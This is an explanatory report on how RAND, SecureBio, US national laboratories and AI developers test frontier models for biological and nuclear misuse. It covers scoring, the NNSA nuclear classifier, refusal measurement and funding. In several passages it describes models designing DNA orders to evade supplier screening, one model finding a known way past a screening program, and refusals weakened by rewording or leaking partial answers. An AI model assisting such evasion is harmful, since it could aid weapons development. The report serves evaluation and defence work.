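Longer answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice questions, and expert graders are expensive. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade models' step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers said they needed to study the software's accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions.

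In 2026 RAND turned to AI agents, models that can use software and carry out a task in many steps. *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (February 2026) tested eight of them on designing pieces of DNA, working with a benchtop machine that makes DNA, and writing laboratory protocols. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. Guest, who had co-written the 2024 study with the null result, and McKelvey, who had argued that the risk was real, worked on this study, according to the author list in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post.

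RAND then tested whether agents could use biological design tools, specialised software that can, for example, predict how a mutation will affect a virus or propose a new protein. In *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) explained that these tools could speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but that people could also repurpose them to develop new pathogens. For its index of the tools, RAND counted more than 1,100 released since 2019. Many are hard to use without training, but an agent might remove that difficulty.

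Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models, four closed and three with weights that anyone can download. They first asked the agents to choose the right tool for a job. On plain multiple-choice questions with 53 options, six of the seven scored above 80 per cent. All seven, including the models that answered nearly every question, did worse on a separate set of questions that described a realistic and sometimes risky project.

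The agents then had to operate two tools. In one exercise, they had to reproduce published predictions of how well a virus variant would escape the immune system. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined every request that involved Lassa virus. Many of the models that attempted the exercise often succeeded, and failures frequently came from a single mistake. Lee and colleagues thought it likely that a diligent person working with the agent would catch some of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably improve the results.

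These were early steps in a design process. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether any protein the agents designed would function. They also ended each attempt at the first refusal, which affects the score. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that the meaning of such results depends on design choices that evaluators often leave unstated.

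Between 2023 and 2026 the models improved greatly, but RAND also changed its method, so its earlier, more reassuring results can't be compared directly with its later, more alarming ones. The 2024 study compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. The agent tests have no human participants to compare, so they show that agents can do more of the work but not how much more a person could achieve with one.

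### Who pays, and what public access cannot test

RAND paid for the red-team study from gifts and its own operating income. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology ran the agent tests. By 2026 the center's donors included the Pew Charitable Trusts, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Lee and colleagues. None of the donors they name is an AI developer, though Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

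Philanthropic money can also bias research. In December 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics feared that donors who already expected a catastrophe would influence both the evidence and the rules. RAND says that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and that it screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses their funders. The null result of January 2024 is modest evidence in RAND's favour, since it did not help anyone who wanted to show that the models were dangerous.

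RAND has had some help from the industry. Mouton and colleagues thanked unnamed AI laboratories for enabling secure access to the models. Gryphon, which worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same period, helped design the study and supplied two of the eight judges and 18 participants. For the 2026 agent tests, RAND used the closed models through the developers' APIs, the connections they offer to outside programmers.

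An institute with only public access cannot test a model before its release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before the launch, but RAND published its results on the model on 25 June 2026, too late to affect OpenAI's decision to launch it. Developers could give policy institutes earlier access, but Ho and Berg suspected that developers found in-house testing simpler.

Outsiders also cannot switch off the safeguards or ask for a helpful-only version. This matters less for models with downloadable weights. The three in RAND's study seldom refused to choose a tool, and they did about as well as the closed models on the plain questions. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Lee and colleagues expected to be among the most capable models in the study, refused so often that neither could be properly tested on the virus exercise. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could have supplied versions that would answer.

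## US national laboratories as testing partners, 2024 to 2026

RAND needed a developer's help to test a model without its safeguards. Developers need the US government's help to test their models for nuclear risks, because the government controls the knowledge needed to judge the models' answers.

### Why nobody sells nuclear tests

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts a category of information called Restricted Data. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, a rule known as "born secret", whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born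 Secret”?* that the rule applies even to a student who works out such information alone.

In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Morland had relied on public information and interviews with scientists and officials. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained together certain concepts that nobody had published together before, and a court temporarily blocked it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, had designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

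Language models are good at combining scattered public facts, as Morland and Phillips did, so a model might produce Restricted Data without having been trained on a secret document. Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat such an answer as an illegal disclosure. They argue that if anyone can download a model and retrieve nuclear secrets from it, its weights may themselves be born secret. If the model is closed and its developer can filter its output, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. This is a prediction about the courts, which are not bound by the Progressive ruling. The Act also punishes only people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the information will be used to injure it.

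A list of detailed questions about nuclear weapon design, together with the correct answers, would be Restricted Data even if a private consultancy had written it. Marking a model's answers is just as sensitive, because telling a developer that an answer is right confirms what the developer could only guess before. Only people with a government clearance may handle such material, so only they can write the hardest questions or judge the replies. A consultancy also could not easily find out which of its questions were safe to keep, because only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether information generated privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data. Neither may delegate the decision. Biology has no comparable rule, so SecureBio can write and keep its own questions about viruses.

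The law may also discourage developers from looking for nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about weapons could help the government show that it had "reason to believe" its model was dangerous. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company is safer not knowing what its model can do. Testing with the government reduces this incentive to avoid testing, because the officials who would enforce the law learn what the model can do no later than the developer does.

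### Anthropic and the NNSA

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

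Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found when it tested Claude, including whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

Axios also asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic lasted at least into the following summer. After a year of red teaming to measure the risk, they built a classifier as a safeguard to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025.

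NNSA staff could not tell Anthropic everything they knew about what to look for. They used what they had learned from red teaming to list indicators that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

Anthropic also wanted to keep its users' conversations private, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts, which it generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier had correctly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

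Neither side had to reveal its secrets, so the procedure is a good model for other fields where testers hold classified knowledge. But Anthropic cannot tell by itself whether the list leaves out something important. If weapons designers know of a dangerous line of questioning that they cannot describe at the lower level of classification, the classifier may miss it.

### What 96 per cent accuracy means

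In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Its only mistakes were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts. Harmful prompts must therefore have been about 73 per cent of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2).

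The mix of real conversations is very different. Suppose Claude's users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. At the published rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of those. The usefulness of its warnings would then depend almost entirely on how often it mistakenly flags the 999,900 harmless ones.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real cases among all flags |
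|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 3.7 per cent | 37,000 | about 1 in 390 |

The test produced no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it does not show whether a flag is usually right or almost always wrong. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless prompts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, and one with a lower error rate would have a better chance.

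Overall accuracy is even less informative when the harmful cases are rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.99 per cent of these million conversations correctly but miss all 100 real cases. A classifier that caught 95 of those cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other conversations would be far more useful, though only 99 per cent accurate.

Anthropic inferred from the clean result that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But it also ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, and when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

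That second step matters more than the headline figure. In the 1 per cent row of the table, if the second step dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept all the real cases, about 100 false alarms and 95 real cases would remain, few enough for a small team to read. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real conversations and caught prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But the company gave no error rates for real use.

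The detection rate may also be lower in practice. Anthropic described its artificial prompts as clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but a person who wants help with a bomb has good reason to be unclear. Someone whose question gets through once in twenty attempts can also keep trying, although each attempt is another chance to be detected.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compared the classifier to a spam filter. The comparison fairly describes the software, but Anthropic and the NNSA had to invent most of their examples of dangerous conversations because they lacked the large supply of real ones that spam filters learn from.

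### OpenAI and Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI announced that it would work with Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico to test how much GPT-4o helped people with physical laboratory work in biology (OpenAI, 2024). The model could take in speech and images as well as text. Classification law was not the main obstacle in biology, and Los Alamos had working laboratories, biologists to supervise the participants, and a board that could approve research on people.

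The plan addressed a weakness of OpenAI's trial with Gryphon, which had tested only written answers. Experts and novices would carry out safe, standard procedures as proxies for dangerous ones. They might put foreign genetic material into a host organism, keep cells alive in culture or separate them in a centrifuge. A participant who got stuck could point a camera at the equipment and ask the model what was wrong. In its own announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts as participants. It also said that earlier evaluations had found a "mild uplift" from GPT-4 on written tasks, although OpenAI's trial had found no statistically significant effect.

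In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues reported the results of a pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The study was much smaller than the announcement had suggested, with ten participants and no experts. All ten were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet alone, and the other five also used o1, a later OpenAI model that they consulted by typing.

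The researchers had dropped the version with voice and video after trying it on volunteers. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to the written instructions. Its advice about equipment was also poor, and often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The text model made few of these mistakes, but users said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

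Over about three days, each participant had to insert a ring of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria, and get them to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, confirmed proinsulin for three people with o1 and two without.

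Differences this small are very weak evidence about whether o1 helped. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt about half the time. With five people in each group, a gap must be at least four people to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Once three of the internet users had finished, a significant final result was impossible, because even if all five people in the o1 group had finished, it would have been only two people ahead.

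Romero-Severson and colleagues recognized the problem and recommended choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without the model, since an easier task leaves little room for the model to help. Experts had also stepped in when participants got stuck, which may have helped both groups finish and makes the comparison harder to interpret.

They also argued that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use the model and should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. The argument is partly right. Watching people work revealed the red-button problem, which no score would have shown, and suggested that a model could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment as a possible safeguard. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know how much the model helps, and variation between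 people is a reason to recruit more of them. The researchers themselves wanted large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, whose findings could then be turned into cheaper automated tests.

The laboratory's publicity made a stronger claim than the paper. In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings showed ways AI can uplift novices' skills. The paper, published five months later, said only that the results were "consistent with" uplift. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, so the result was out of date. Larger trials by contractors have since provided better evidence on the same question.

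### Who pays, who publishes and what the laboratories gain

Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund, not with OpenAI's money. OpenAI supplied the models, and two of its employees gave technical help. All four authors worked for the laboratory. They published a table of each participant's results for each day, which lets readers correct the text's inconsistent account of the second attempts. They did not state whether OpenAI could review the paper before publication.

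The government has much more control over publication in the nuclear work. If the NNSA reported that Claude had answered a particular question correctly, it would be confirming a secret. Anthropic could publish the classifier's scores because they describe a filter and contain no weapons information. The industry is also cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, where developers discuss these risks, releases material only after expert review. Anthropic did not say who paid for the NNSA's time.

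The laboratories also want AI models for their own research. Sandia, one of the three NNSA laboratories, gave its employees a chat tool for sensitive but unclassified questions in May 2024, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2025). OpenAI later installed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore can also use. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event where more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried the company's models on problems from their own fields and gave it expert feedback for developing future ones.

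### From testing to the Genesis Mission

By the end of 2025, scientific collaboration in these partnerships had grown far beyond the testing. In December, OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding that covers the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The memorandum sets up a way to share information and negotiate later agreements on particular projects, such as fusion energy. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions the Los Alamos biology study mostly as one of several examples of a growing partnership.

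Developers can also go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models for national security risks before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had been evaluating the company's models in hacking, chemistry and biology for more than a year under a voluntary agreement.

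CAISI could be a useful go-between, matching any developer's model with the laboratory that has the right clearances. In Anthropic's account of the nuclear work, however, the company dealt directly with the NNSA and the laboratories. Zhang and Henderson warn that such private channels may work for a handful of big developers, but that smaller ones, whose models are also improving, need a clear procedure for reaching the government's testers. The need is greatest for models with downloadable weights, since developers cannot recall a released model if it turns out to contain nuclear secrets.

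Relying on the government also exposes a developer to political disputes. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the Pentagon demanded that AI be available to it for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic wanted to keep some limits. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American.

It is unclear whether the dispute interrupted the nuclear tests. The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so a dispute over military contracts need not have affected it, but that department and the military answer to the same president. Anthropic could keep using the classifier either way, because it already has the list of indicators and runs the software itself. But without cleared staff to question each new Claude model, Anthropic could not find out whether the model had learned something the list does not cover,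 and it could not buy such testing elsewhere.

### A government that tests, buys and promotes AI

The government also buys the models its laboratories test, and it wants American AI companies to succeed. When the nuclear tests became public in November 2024, Anthropic's head of national security policy said the tests would advance "American leadership" as well as safety. A week earlier, Anthropic had joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to US intelligence agencies, and OpenAI already had deals with the Treasury and NASA. Axios described the developers as racing for government contracts.

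One worry is that a laboratory will be lenient with a model it depends on. Scientists at Los Alamos who use OpenAI's models every day might be worse off if their colleagues found those models too dangerous to release. Romero-Severson and colleagues declared no conflict of interest beyond their access to the models. That is reasonable for the four of them, but it does not settle whether the laboratory has a conflict. Still, the paper shows little sign of favouritism. It describes faults in OpenAI's product and makes clear that uplift may have occurred.

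The nuclear testers have stronger reasons to be strict. The NNSA exists partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would share the blame if a model it had tested helped someone build one. It does not depend on testing fees, as a small contractor may. Being a customer can even make an agency stricter, because an agency that runs a model on its own computers wants to know its faults.

The risk is probably greater among the more senior officials who decide what happens after a bad result. They might hesitate to delay a model that the Department of Energy wants for the Genesis Mission, or be quicker to act against a company that has refused the Pentagon's terms. They could then ignore a tester's honest work or use it against the company in a contract dispute.

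Secrecy makes such pressure hard to detect. Anyone can check the Los Alamos figures participant by participant, but outsiders have to take the word of Anthropic and the NNSA about the nuclear tests. Publishing the results of those tests would defeat their purpose, but congressional staff with the necessary clearances could examine the results and ask what the government did when a test went badly.

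## SecureBio's tests, from virology questions to pre-release reports

Because the nuclear secrecy laws do not cover viruses, SecureBio has been able to build its own collection of biology tests, which it runs on models from competing developers. Its AI team includes virologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy specialists. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the team tripled in 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in their model reports or risk policies. The team has also won work from CAISI and the European Union's AI Office.

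SecureBio also helps build some of the safeguards that it later tests. It has given developers training data and lists of dangerous biological topics so that they can filter hazardous material out of what their models learn from.

### How the virology test works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures AI models' practical knowledge, in April 2025. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in an interview quoted in eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* that earlier models had shown plenty of theoretical knowledge but little practical knowledge.

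Virologists wrote questions about problems in laboratory work such as isolating a virus, altering its genes or growing cells in culture. They wanted questions that required specialist knowledge but that a competent virologist should be able to answer. Other experts then checked the answers. Many questions came with an image, because a virologist has to recognise some problems by sight. The writers left out openly hazardous material and the general methods that any molecular biologist uses. The test therefore covers skills useful for both vaccine research and weapons work, but no question is about making a weapon.

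An invented question about baking shows how the scoring works. A baker stirs dried yeast into just-boiled water, mixes the dough and leaves it in a warm kitchen for an hour, but it does not rise. Which of these changes would help next time?

- (a) Letting the water cool until it is lukewarm.
- (b) Leaving the dough for three hours instead of one.
- (c) Using twice as much yeast in the same boiling water.
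- (d) Mixing the yeast with the flour and adding lukewarm water.
- (e) Adding more salt.

Boiling water kills yeast, so only (a) and (d) are correct. On an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options, a guesser has a 20 per cent chance of being right. Here each of the five statements can be ticked or left blank, which makes 32 possible answers. Only one earns credit, so a guesser has about a 3 per cent chance. With four statements the chance would be 6 per cent, and with ten it would be 0.1 per cent. A baker who ticks (a) and (d) but also ticks (b) gets no credit, despite judging four of the five statements correctly.

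This rule also magnifies differences between good candidates. Suppose every question has six statements, and a candidate has the same probability of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The expected score is then that probability raised to the sixth power. The experts' average of 22.1 per cent corresponds to judging about 78 per cent of statements correctly. OpenAI's o3, the best model in April 2025, scored 43.8 per cent, which corresponds to about 87 per cent. These figures are rough, because real questions vary in length and a candidate's mistakes tend to cluster, but they show that o3 could double the experts' score without judging twice as many statements correctly.

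### The expert baseline

The experts answered only questions from their own specialties, and they could use the internet. This made the comparison harder for the models, because a virologist who has spent a career on one family of viruses may know little about working with another. The researchers compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. o3 did better than 94 per cent of the 36 experts (34 of them), according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

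Other companies' models also beat the experts' average. eWeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 per cent and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6 per cent. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that even GPT-4o, released in 2024, had matched the median virologist. The public had therefore been using models at these experts' level for many months before any test could show it. The forum post sensibly concludes that developers should test more rigorously before a launch.

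### Later knowledge tests and the dashboard

SecureBio built two further tests on the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that every molecular biology laboratory uses. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. A third test, World Class Bio, has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Candidates write their own answers, and graders check them against a list of points that an answer must include or leave out. SecureBio keeps all three tests private.

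In 2026 SecureBio put its scores on a public dashboard that covers nine companies' models over more than three years. It runs every model with the same settings and combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method of Epoch AI's general index of model ability. The scores are still rising, and leading models now score higher than the human experts. The table gives results for two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 (from SecureBio's report) and GPT-5.6 Sol (from OpenAI's system card).

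| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release version | GPT-5.6 Sol, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert on the virology test, and the second from any company, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. On World Class Bio, one expert did better than GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions. When experts answer so few questions, luck can change the share of them that a model outperforms.

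The 15-point rise on World Class Bio is probably overstated. SecureBio and OpenAI now both give GPT-5.5 a score of 59.7 per cent, which puts Sol about nine points ahead. The higher score for GPT-5.5 may come from its released version, which SecureBio had planned to test as well. Scores on the virology test have risen more slowly, and even GPT-6 Astra reached only 55.78 per cent. Either progress on practical virology has slowed or the remaining questions do not separate strong models well, a problem that Ellison and colleagues found in many biology benchmarks.

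High scores would mean little if models had seen the answers during training. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and tells them only their overall scores, so that they cannot work on particular questions. It also keeps some tasks secret and checks whether models do worse on those. It adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help reveal whether a test has leaked onto the internet. OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio for its own virology test, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

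### Tests of what agents can do

Each question in the virology test is a single exchange, as Cai pointed out, whereas an AI agent can search, write code and correct its own mistakes. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks related to assembling DNA. One was to design short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, and another was to write a program for a laboratory robot that does the joining. The third tested whether an agent could design an order that would get past the software DNA suppliers use to screen for dangerous sequences. SecureBio has not published the instructions for that task.

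For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience who had programmed in Python for at least two years. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. The biologists averaged 33 per cent on designing the pieces, 22 per cent on evading the screening and 20 per cent on programming the robot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro programmed the robot perfectly in all ten attempts. Gemini also scored highest on evading the screening, at 78 per cent.

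Liu and colleagues reported that all eight models beat the median expert on all three tasks, but this overstates the results for the screening task. Three models refused every attempt at it, and a fourth refused more than 90 per cent. Only the other four have usable scores, and all of them beat the experts.

The human scores may also be too low. SecureBio paid $200 per task, or $40 an hour for an expert who used all five hours, whereas most of OpenAI's GPT-4 testers had earned about $100 an hour. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that biologists would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, not by writing a program. Some experts lost marks for programming errors, so the test partly measured their coding skill.

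The researchers checked the robot task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote programs for a real robot while a human assistant, who did not edit the code, sent the model photographs of the equipment and any error messages. The robot correctly assembled DNA from a standard commercial kit in all three experiments. This is good evidence for the robot task, but SecureBio has no similar check for the other two tasks.

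SecureBio has two other tests for agents. ABLE has nine tasks from a protein-design project, such as choosing a design tool and selecting the best candidates from its output. According to Mueller and Donoughe, agents in 2025 could use the tools well but applied their knowledge unevenly over a long project. ReproBAIT is the exercise in which Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from their scientific papers.

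### BioTIER and the quality of safeguards

Unlike the earlier tests, which measure ability, BioTIER measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions while still answering harmless ones. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts by hand and approved them in three rounds of review, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 249 of the prompts no matter who asks, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe, and answer another 149 only for verified researchers. It thinks models should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects.

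SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The share of dangerous prompts they refused ranged from less than 10 per cent to almost all, and no model with downloadable weights refused even half of them. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and none answered fewer than 75 per cent. When cautious models wrongly refused, the question was usually close to a dangerous subject, which suggests that developers can make their models safer without blocking ordinary science.

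Safeguard scores can change from one day to the next because a developer can alter its filters without releasing a new model. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent after Google added filters outside the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer over the same period, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A score from before a model's launch may therefore soon be out of date.

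A single score can also hide which questions a model answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts. If "high-risk" means all 398 prompts that the public should not get answers to, a model that refused all 249 catastrophic prompts and none of the other 149 would score 63 per cent, almost the same as Sol. A model that answered about a third of the prompts in each group would also score about the same, but would be far more dangerous. SecureBio's summary gives only the combined figure. If "high-risk" means only the catastrophic prompts, Sol answered about a third of the questions that SecureBio thinks no model should answer for anybody.

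BioTIER does not yet include jailbreaks or non-English prompts. SecureBio estimates that models with downloadable weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, strong safeguards on a closed model give limited protection, because anyone it refuses can soon use a permissive model that is almost as capable.

### How refusals distort ability scores

SecureBio corrects ability scores for refusals by leaving out the refused questions, and the choice of method can change which model looks better. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 per cent after this correction and refused about 16 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent and refused 4.9 per cent. If both are corrected scores, the alternatives look like this:

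| Treatment of refused questions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 48% | 51% |
| Leave out | 57% | 53% |
| Count as right | 64% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 scores ahead if refusals count as wrong and behind if they do not. Leaving refusals out is a reasonable compromise, but it assumes the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. That is doubtful, because a model refuses the questions that seem most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

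A model's corrected score becomes less reliable as it refuses more questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but its score is based on less than a tenth of the test because it refused the rest. SecureBio marks such results on its charts, and Liu and colleagues label a score low-confidence once a model has refused half of the attempts.

The correction also depends on separating refusals from answers, and GPT-5.5 often mixed the two. In ABLE, it would say that it could not help, offer a safer alternative and then give much of what the original task required. In every run of the planning task, it said that it could not help, yet it still earned marks. SecureBio excluded all these runs from the corrected score, even those in which the model had completed the work. This was consistent, but it discarded evidence of what GPT-5.5 could do. A safeguard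 test that only counted statements of refusal would make the opposite mistake, because it would count runs as refusals even when the model had given the information.

### The pre-release work on GPT-5.5 and Sol

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous questions, but the model still refused some questions because of its training. These refusals limited both the ABLE results and the questioning by hand. The three scientists who questioned the model had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, but it refused so often in two of their specialties that they had difficulty finding out how much it knew.

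When GPT-5.5 did answer, its scientific reasoning impressed the scientists. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real, still unpublished study. It also misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the expert pointed it out. The scientists thought its tendency to give general direction instead of practical detail would probably make it less useful to novices. They were more concerned about experienced people, who could use such direction to find a project's obstacles and choose the right design tools.

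SecureBio could not fairly compare the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 because it had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on and GPT-5.5 with them off. GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous BioTIER prompts, but SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the model would behave after its public release.

Sol's launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright, so SecureBio learned that the safeguard worked but not how capable the model was. The helpful-only version set a new record on the task. On most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker. On ABLE, SecureBio reported results for the guarded model, which did better than any other model on the tasks it attempted but refused the highest-level planning.

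### SecureBio's account and OpenAI's

OpenAI summarised SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 in five paragraphs of the system card. It repeated SecureBio's main conclusion, that the model could still help experts with sophisticated planning, and its warning that it had not tested jailbreaks systematically. The two accounts differ on the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, whereas SecureBio wrote in its public report that the model's behaviour was "consistent with" models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI left out SecureBio's findings that rewording a request could weaken a refusal and that some refusals contained part of the answer. OpenAI may have relied on a private version of the report, but the system card alone would give readers a better impression of the safeguards than SecureBio's public report suggests.

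OpenAI reported Sol's benchmark scores more precisely than SecureBio's own summary did, and was at least as frank about the danger. It said the model could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience, while SecureBio wrote of "meaningful expert uplift". OpenAI also reported ReproBAIT scores of 85 per cent for the helpful-only version of Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's summary gives 82 per cent for Sol. If both reports are right, only the helpful-only version, which the public cannot use, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on that test.

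OpenAI again wrote less about the safeguards. Its summary of SecureBio's work leaves out the BioTIER result and the finding that Sol occasionally volunteered hazardous information when the filters were off. SecureBio ran BioTIER only after the limited release on 26 June, however, and may not have finished it when OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. For both system cards, readers needed SecureBio's separate report to learn about the weaknesses in the safeguards, though two cards are too few to establish a pattern.

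### From beating experts to real danger

These scores raise concerns about a real threat because practical virology used to require years in a laboratory or access to someone with that experience. A model that troubleshoots better than specialists in their own fields could make that expertise available to anyone. The virology test may understate how much a model can help, since a real user can ask follow-up questions.

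But a test question already describes the experiment, includes the relevant details and lists the possible explanations. A novice whose experiment fails has to notice what went wrong and describe it to the model, and may leave out the detail that matters. The experts' low scores are another reason for caution. People who average 22 per cent on this test still do successful virology, because they can repeat an experiment, consult a colleague and learn from the result. The test must therefore measure something other than the ability to get an experiment to work.

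Models do not outscore experts on every test, and the result depends on the questions and the experts used for comparison. On an OpenAI test that requires short written answers about errors in common laboratory procedures, Sol scored 43.5 per cent, below the 54 per cent of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a similar test built from unpublished procedures, it scored 48 per cent, above the expert mark of 36.4 per cent.

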